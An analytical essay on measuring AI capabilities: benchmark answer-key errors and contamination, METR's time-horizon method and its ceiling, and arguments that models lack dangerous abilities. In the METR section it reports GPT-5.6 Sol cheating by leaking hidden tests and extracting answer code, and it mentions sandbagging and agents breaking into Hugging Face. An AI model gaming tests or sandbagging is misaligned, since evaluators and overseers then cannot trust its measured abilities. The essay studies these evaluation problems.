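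Ríos traces the errors to how the organisers chose questions, which was meant to produce an exam that the leading models would fail. As with OpenAI's 138 tasks, choosing questions that models fail also selects faulty ones. Careful reviewers could remove most of these, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

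### How testers detect contamination

Errors in the answer key usually lower a model's score, while contamination usually raises it. Contamination can also offset the errors, because a model trained on the answer key can reproduce its wrong answers and be marked correct.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to ask a model to recite the test. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the hidden tests, and let it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns each. Another model judged how much task-specific detail the answers revealed, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so when given little more than the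 task's identification number.

Recitation is strong evidence that a model saw the material in training, but failure to recite is only weak evidence against exposure, because a model may have learned something useful from a solution without being able to quote it. The method also doesn't show how many points the exposure added. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were strongly contaminated or estimate what the scores would be without them. Its claim that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure is plausible, but the examples it published are not enough to establish it.

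Testers can also look for unlikely successes on faulty questions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. This shows that the model used outside knowledge, but not that it had seen the benchmark, because a programmer who had read the release notes might have remembered the same detail. The method works only when testers already know which questions are faulty, and even then a model can sometimes guess a hidden requirement.

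A third approach compares a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer could not. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on both sets. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what leakage would produce. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

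This comparison would miss a fair amount of cheating. Epoch withheld the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the gap would have to reach about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The withheld problems may also be easier or have contained fewer errors, and either difference could hide a real advantage from leaked solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, likewise did much better on the withheld Tier 4 problems, scoring 50% on them and 18% on the rest.

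Testers can avoid the question of access by writing new questions, as researchers did when they found the drop on GSM8K that Bean and colleagues mention. But it is difficult to make the new questions exactly as hard as the old ones. Even a secret, newly written question can have a solution that is already available. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules allowed the search, and the problem's author had not known about the preprint.

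### Can we compare defect rates?

SWE-bench Verified has the highest published defect rate of these benchmarks, but the rates may not be a fair way to rank them. Auditors mostly examined these benchmarks only after the scores had disappointed them or reached the top of the range, so the rates may reflect the auditors' reasons for looking as much as the quality of the tests.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they counted | Result |
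|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | Serious flaws in tests or descriptions | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by an automated filter | Broken tasks | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 |
| FrontierMath | The original 350 problems | Problems corrected or removed | 42% of the 350 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology | Answers that published research contradicts | About 30% of the 321 |

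These percentages have different denominators and definitions, so they should not be used to rank the benchmarks. A benchmark without a published defect rate is not necessarily sound. Epoch's figure for FrontierMath rose from 7% to 42% after a closer, AI-assisted review. OpenAI notes that better models have made defects easier to find, so a low rate from 2024 may only mean that the auditors had weaker tools.

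The audits are still useful despite this objection. The 82 tasks that OpenAI identified in SWE-bench Verified are flawed regardless of why it looked for them. Flawed tasks therefore make up at least 16.4% of the benchmark, which is enough to make comparisons between models that score around 80% unreliable. The more serious problem is that late audits are one-sided. An auditor who starts from models' failures will find questions where good answers are marked wrong and miss those where bad answers are marked right, so the corrections will tend to raise scores.

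Before releasing a benchmark, its designers could avoid most of these problems by having outsiders check a random sample of questions, including ones that models answer correctly, against a published list of defects. If 30% of the questions were faulty, a sample of 100 would usually give an estimate within about nine percentage points of the true rate.

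## Measuring beyond the longest tasks in METR's suite

Even a benchmark with no faulty questions cannot measure further progress once models can do its hardest tasks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures models by their time horizons, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work, which, unlike percentages, have no maximum. But METR can measure time horizons only up to about the length of its longest tasks, and by the spring of 2026 the best models were close to that limit.

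### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score each task as passed or failed. In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 (METR, 2026). The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

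METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

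Next, METR runs the model on every task, typically six to eight times, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

This is the same S-shaped success curve as before, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty and the logarithm of h as the ability. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

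METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives them less weight. Each task in a family of nine, for example, counts a third as much as a task on its own. To get a confidence interval, METR redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task, because some are harder for it than others. METR's page gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

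### Why the upper limit disappears

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, testers need both shorter and longer tasks. The table shows three curves for an imaginary model that solves 82% of one-hour tasks. The curves match at one hour and separate only slowly as the tasks get longer.

| Task length | Success if the horizon is 5 hours | Success if it is 12 hours | Success if it is 60 hours |
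|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 55% | 66% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 39% | 56% | 68% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 46% | 62% |
| 30 hours | 16% | 37% | 56% |

TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so a 60-hour horizon lies outside the data. With 31 long tasks, the standard error of the success rate on them is about nine percentage points, if we treat each task as one independent trial. At eight hours, the curves for 12-hour and 60-hour horizons are only 12 points apart, so results that fit one will often fit the other reasonably well. The five-hour curve is 17 points below the 12-hour curve there, which makes it easier to rule out. The interval therefore extends much further up than down.

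If a model passed every task, the data would set no upper limit on its time horizon, h, because the fit would keep improving as h increased. The data could still rule out short horizons, which is the asymmetry Barnett and Thiergart describe.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the March correction

The problem first became clear with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those take people.

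On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. It had penalized steep slopes, a common way to keep a curve from following noise too closely, and this made every curve a little too shallow. Most of a strong model's results come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR (2026) described the correction in a note later that month and tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results.

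In one of these tests, METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The estimated horizon at 50% success fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. The original curve was shallow partly because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and dropped to 50% at a shorter task length. The horizon at 80% success rose, as expected, nearly doubling to over two hours.

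The other alternatives lowered the estimate further.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Public tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
| Public tasks left out and human times adjusted | 5.3 hours |

Leaving out the public tasks checks for contamination, because a model might have seen them in training. Doing so changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five long AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. That seems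 right, since Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. But this sensitivity also means that a different choice of long tasks could easily have given a different headline estimate.

The adjustment for human times is based on METR's estimate that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models near the end of the suite. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain and that it could reduce these horizons by anything from nothing to 60%.

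Nearly all the results fall within the published interval, but they cluster near its lower end. The interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling tasks and attempts, but it holds the logistic curve and the human times fixed. Twelve hours is therefore probably too high for the middle of the plausible range, even though the interval extends to 66 hours.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That day it also added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

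The interval shows that a horizon of nine or ten hours would also fit the results, so "at least 16 hours" is not a firm minimum. The upper limit is lower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this is not a good reason to think that Mythos Preview's abilities are more limited. When the estimated horizon is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks, the upper limit depends on a few results and on the shape of the fitted curve.

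These estimates still support the conclusion that both models could do many software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer most of a working day, because METR observed them doing such tasks. How their horizons compare is much less certain, and the ratio of the two estimates, 16 to 12, doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview is.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

Longer tasks alone won't solve the problem of models cheating on tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its expected limits. In one case, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden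 source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's standard rule is to mark these attempts as failures. It also tried the two obvious alternatives.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

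The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model and tasks are the same. 11,400 hours is more than five years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

Each treatment makes an assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid rewarding cheating, but it can underrate ability, because a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

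METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The result depends on the choice of rule and on how many cheating attempts the reviewers catch, and two of the three estimates are far beyond the range the suite can measure. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so another team might have found a different rate.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The judgement may well be correct, but the time horizon provides little evidence for it. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was for confidentiality and did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the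 evaluation as formal oversight.

Cheating also complicates the lower bound. Once a model attacks the scoring program, someone has to read the transcript of a passing run to confirm that the model did the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. Longer tasks take more work to check, and a subtle cheat in a task that takes days may be hard for any reviewer to spot.

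### The update of November 2026

METR released longer tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the new suite, TH2, and reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR estimates that many of the added tasks are far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended.

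The new doubling time doesn't mean that progress has suddenly sped up. METR's earlier figures already varied with the suite and the period.

| Suite and period | Doubling time | Growth in the horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| TH1.1, from 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Original suite, from 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| TH1.1, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
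| TH2 | About 110 days | 10 times |

Moving from the original suite to TH1.1 raised the estimated yearly growth in horizons since 2024 from 10-fold to 17-fold. The two calculations used slightly different sets of models, but METR believes the new tasks probably also had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The choice of tasks can therefore substantially affect the measured speed of progress. In all the estimates, horizons still grow several-fold each year, so the conclusion that growth is rapid on this kind of task is much safer than any particular doubling time.

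Longer tasks raise the ceiling but keep some of the suite's weaknesses. Human times become more expensive to measure as tasks get longer, and if experts estimate most of them instead, as they did for the longest tasks in TH1.1, the estimates will often be wrong by a factor of several. It is also uncertain whether human time remains a good guide to how difficult tasks are for models.

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship and found that it was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five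 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The revised curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots with every set of horizons, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. One shows each task's difficulty for models against the time it takes humans, and the other shows each model's estimated success rate across task lengths. The plots would show, for example, if 50-hour tasks were no harder for models than 10-hour ones. In that case, a rapid rise in a horizon from 10 to 50 hours would be weak evidence of greater ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, because release dates are not used to fit the horizons.

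The November update also tests judgement, which METR's pass-or-fail tasks mostly leave out. In one test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. These results concern work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

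Work that is hard to check automatically is also hard to train for. Developers improve models in coding and mathematics partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, and METR needs automatic checks to score its horizon tasks. The suite therefore concentrates on work where we should expect the fastest progress. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI evaluations, called the more creative tests a welcome change and said that much more work is needed. Two kinds of judgement task are too few to show how large the gap is across research as a whole, but they are a good reason not to assume that the software trend applies to all research.

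### Are the tasks realistic and the human times reliable?

Some critics think the chart had little meaning even before models reached the limits of the task suite. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are far from ordinary software work. A program can score them, they involve no other people or agents, single mistakes seldom have serious consequences, and the environment hardly changes unless the model changes it. METR had graded its original tasks for "messiness", meaning how many features of real work they have. No model it tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues this should have been the headline result.

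METR concedes on its page that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that models do worse on messier tasks, and that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of only what a program can check. It also warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. In its defence, METR points to its follow-up work in other domains, where it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

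Witkin is right about the level, because an employer cannot infer from a horizon of 12 hours on clean tasks what a model will do in a working day. However, the 30% figure describes models up to early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, so we can't use it to judge how newer models do on messy tasks.

Witkin's other main objection is that the human times come from too few people. The original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 of its tasks, about three per task. METR found most of the participants through its employees' professional contacts. It paid participants by the hour, which could reward slow work, but also gave them bonuses for finishing quickly.

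If METR's participants took twice as long as typical experts on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

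ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR averages only the successful times, so if someone gives up after ten hours, those hours don't count toward its estimate of the task's length. Not all errors in the human times therefore exaggerate what models can do. An error that changes with task length could distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

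*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the logistic curve, pointing out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training for the few kinds of task in an important range of lengths. This is a weakness of a small suite, but the example alone is no evidence that any developer has exploited it.

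### Shorter horizons on laboratories' own work

In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* made a more direct comparison with real work, using internal records from OpenAI and Google. It estimated that AI agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success inside OpenAI, and tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

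The choice of 80% matters a good deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. We can fit METR's curve to these rates if we assume that the tasks in each range sit at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
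| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve also became flatter. Naam's claim of slow progress therefore holds for work that has to succeed most of the time, but the same company's data show rapid growth at 50%. Two points per month are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% figures are well below the shortest tasks in the calculation. Naam's own 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the close agreement is partly luck.

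Part of the remaining gap arises because the two scales are based on different people's times. METR uses the times of skilled people who are new to the project. A researcher at OpenAI who knows the code might do the same job in a fraction of the time, so the job appears much shorter in OpenAI's records. Naam cites estimates that this difference can reach a factor of ten, but replies that the gaps are several times larger. Dividing 33 and 41 by ten leaves a factor of three or four. Messier tasks could explain that, but so could errors in the extrapolation, because Naam's benchmark figures were not measured on the models that OpenAI and Google used.

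The companies' records also have a selection problem. Researchers choose which tasks to give to an agent, and they may hand over harder and vaguer ones as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Anthropic's position is harder to assess from outside because the company has published less data of this kind, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

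## Arguing that a model cannot do something dangerous

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how developers used low benchmark scores to argue that their models could not do dangerous things. They reasoned that a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. This argument requires an upper limit on what the model can do, and such limits have become harder to find, as METR discovered with its longest tasks.

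### The steps of a rule-out

Written out in full, a rule-out has four premises:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain capability.
2. Any model with that capability would pass a certain test, if testers brought out its full ability.
3. The testers did bring out this model's full ability.
4. The model failed the test.

If all four premises are true, the model lacks the capability and cannot cause the harm. The logic is valid, so a critic has to show that one of them is false or doubtful.

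When a model passes the test, the test can no longer rule out that the model is dangerous, but passing does not prove that it is. The argument assumes only that every dangerous model would pass, and many harmless ones may pass too. Similarly, every competent surgeon could pass a school biology exam, so failing it is a good reason to think that someone is not a surgeon, but most people who pass are not surgeons.

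This creates a trade-off. With an easy test, we can be more confident that a dangerous model would pass, but harmless models will soon pass too. Lab-Bench, a set of biology research questions that OpenAI used in its safety evaluations, came out in July 2024. Transformer reported that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. The model clearly knew something about laboratory methods, but we still didn't know whether it could guide a beginner through an experiment.

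To see how much a test result should change our minds, suppose we think before the test that there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of the capability after a fail | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly hard, full elicitation | 95% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| Fairly hard, weak elicitation | 50% | 15% | 13% | 45% |
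| Easy, full elicitation | 99% | 90% | 2% | 22% |

A fail on the fairly hard test is reassuring if the test was run properly, but much less so if half of all capable models would have failed it. A pass on the easy test raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 22%, but a developer that hoped to lower that chance to 2% now needs other evidence.

### How weak elicitation breaks the argument

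It is especially hard to verify that testers brought out a model's full ability, because nobody can observe that ability independently of the tests. Testers can list the prompts and tools they tried, but someone else may find better ones. If a new harness raises the score, the earlier argument that the model lacked the ability was weaker than it looked, but if the score stays the same, testers have learned only that this harness does not help.

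One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether the model could time harmful one-time actions to be most effective. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic acknowledged that the model was under-elicited enough to undermine its confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. Mowshowitz would assume from then on that future models have the ability. That is a sensible precaution for this ability, because a failure under poor elicitation barely changes our estimate of whether a model has it.

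Outside testers may have very little time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for three working days. Mowshowitz thinks this is enough only for limited automated tests. An early snapshot may also be less capable than the released model. Even if testers had ample time, a model that was sandbagging could mislead them.

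Testers can also miss a dangerous ability by making too few attempts. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, a tester who makes one attempt will miss the ability 70% of the time, and one who makes ten will miss it 3% of the time. If the success rate is 5%, ten attempts will miss the ability 60% of the time, and a tester needs 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. An attacker who can retry freely may need only one success, so an argument that a model lacks the ability should allow for at least as many attempts as the attacker could make.

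### AISI's cyber range and OpenAI's Critical level

AISI tests models' hacking abilities on cyber ranges, which are isolated practice networks. A full attack on one of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, but the three successes are enough to show that the model can finish the attack.

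When an attack takes many steps, a model can seem further from being able to carry it out than it is. If an attack has 32 independent steps and a model cannot recover from errors, a model that succeeds at 85% of steps will complete the attack about once in 180 attempts, and one that succeeds at 96% will complete it about once in four. A tester who counted only complete attacks would see almost no successes until the model was close to succeeding regularly, so the number of steps completed gives an earlier warning.

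After those three successes, testers could no longer use AISI's range to argue that Mythos Preview cannot carry out a long attack on a network. The successes do not show that the model could break into a well-defended company, where people may notice the intruder and respond. To rule that out, testers would need a harder range that the model fails. Evidence can also come from outside the planned test, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

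Failing to rule out a dangerous capability is different from finding one, as OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra show. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its safety policy. This meant only that OpenAI could not show that Astra was below that level, so Astra might still have been below it. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the level, the first of its models to do so.

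A cautious developer may apply the same safeguards whether it has found a dangerous ability in a model or simply cannot rule one out. This is reasonable, because wrongly assuming that a model is harmless could do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards would. However, we should not count every "cannot rule out" as a discovery that a model has a dangerous ability.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

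Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. The concern is that a model that does much of the work of building its successors would speed up development and leave less time to check each new model. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the upper limit of those tests. Anthropic then based its decision on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not do the job.

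The researchers' opinions have some value because people who work with a model every day see how often they have to correct it, which a benchmark may miss. But there were only 16 researchers. Even if they were a random sample and all answered no, as many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't show that the majority was right, because colleagues with similar experience of a model can all make the same mistake. The researchers also work for the company that wants to release the model, which could bias their answers.

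That month, Anthropic also introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its thresholds and safeguards. Under this version, the company publishes Risk Reports in which it argues how large each risk is. In the February report, it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

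METR (2026) reviewed this argument and found the evidence inadequate. It thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's previous research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are difficult to get. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results.

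METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research before it can do all of it, and that this too could contribute to a catastrophe. No survey or test of full automation could settle this objection, because the objection is to the first premise of the rule-out, that the harm requires the capability in question.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. Since the release, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do the work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. The lack of such reports is useful evidence once many people have used a model, but a developer cannot have that evidence before release.

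Anthropic's full case was somewhat stronger than its public one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists unpublished material that Anthropic shared, including an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster AI research, and details of follow-up with survey participants. But outsiders could not use this material to check the argument.

Harder tasks showed an upper limit on models' abilities again, but not for long. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions three AI research tasks from the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model. Each task would take a person more than 40 hours, and the model completed two. Its failure on the third is weak evidence that it could not do a junior researcher's job.

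### A threshold based on the pace of progress

The version of the policy in effect since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

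A rate of progress has no maximum score, so this threshold avoids one problem with fixed tasks. But Anthropic still measures progress largely with benchmarks. It also has to choose a baseline, and it needs results from several models before it can estimate a new rate.

The results in 2026 came from quite different kinds of evidence.

| Date | Source | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.6 | Opinions of 16 staff | Model cannot replace an entry-level remote researcher |
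| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Internal estimates of the speed-up | Less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal estimates of the speed-up | At least 1.5 times, but no sustained doubling |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Benchmark scores of released and unreleased models | 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| 10 November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | Current pace and expectations for the next models | Threshold treated as reached |

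The August result was much closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the Risk Report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "About two" would have been a better description, because the uncertainty was much larger than the distance to the threshold.

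METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought that these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent, because a model can be unlikely to cause a catastrophe even when evaluators can no longer rule out that it has a dangerous capability.

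### What METR measured at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

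The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is strong evidence that scores on this index have risen faster, but it doesn't settle whether the rate has doubled, because 2 lies well inside it. To rule out a doubling, Anthropic would need an upper limit below 2.

The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

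The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, for a different reason. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which he thinks could have caused a single jump in ability rather than a lasting increase in the rate of progress, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Earlier figures from Anthropic show why this is possible. Its leading models had been gaining 13.6 points a year on the index, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, about five months of progress at the old rate. But Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, was only one point above the trend.

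Mowshowitz writes that METR's data on newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to about 1.9, and argues that a single jump can no longer explain the scores. After a single jump, we would expect later models to follow a line parallel to the old trend, but METR's higher estimate suggests that their scores rise more steeply. However, we cannot determine a new rate precisely from a few models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is an important reply to Ord, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

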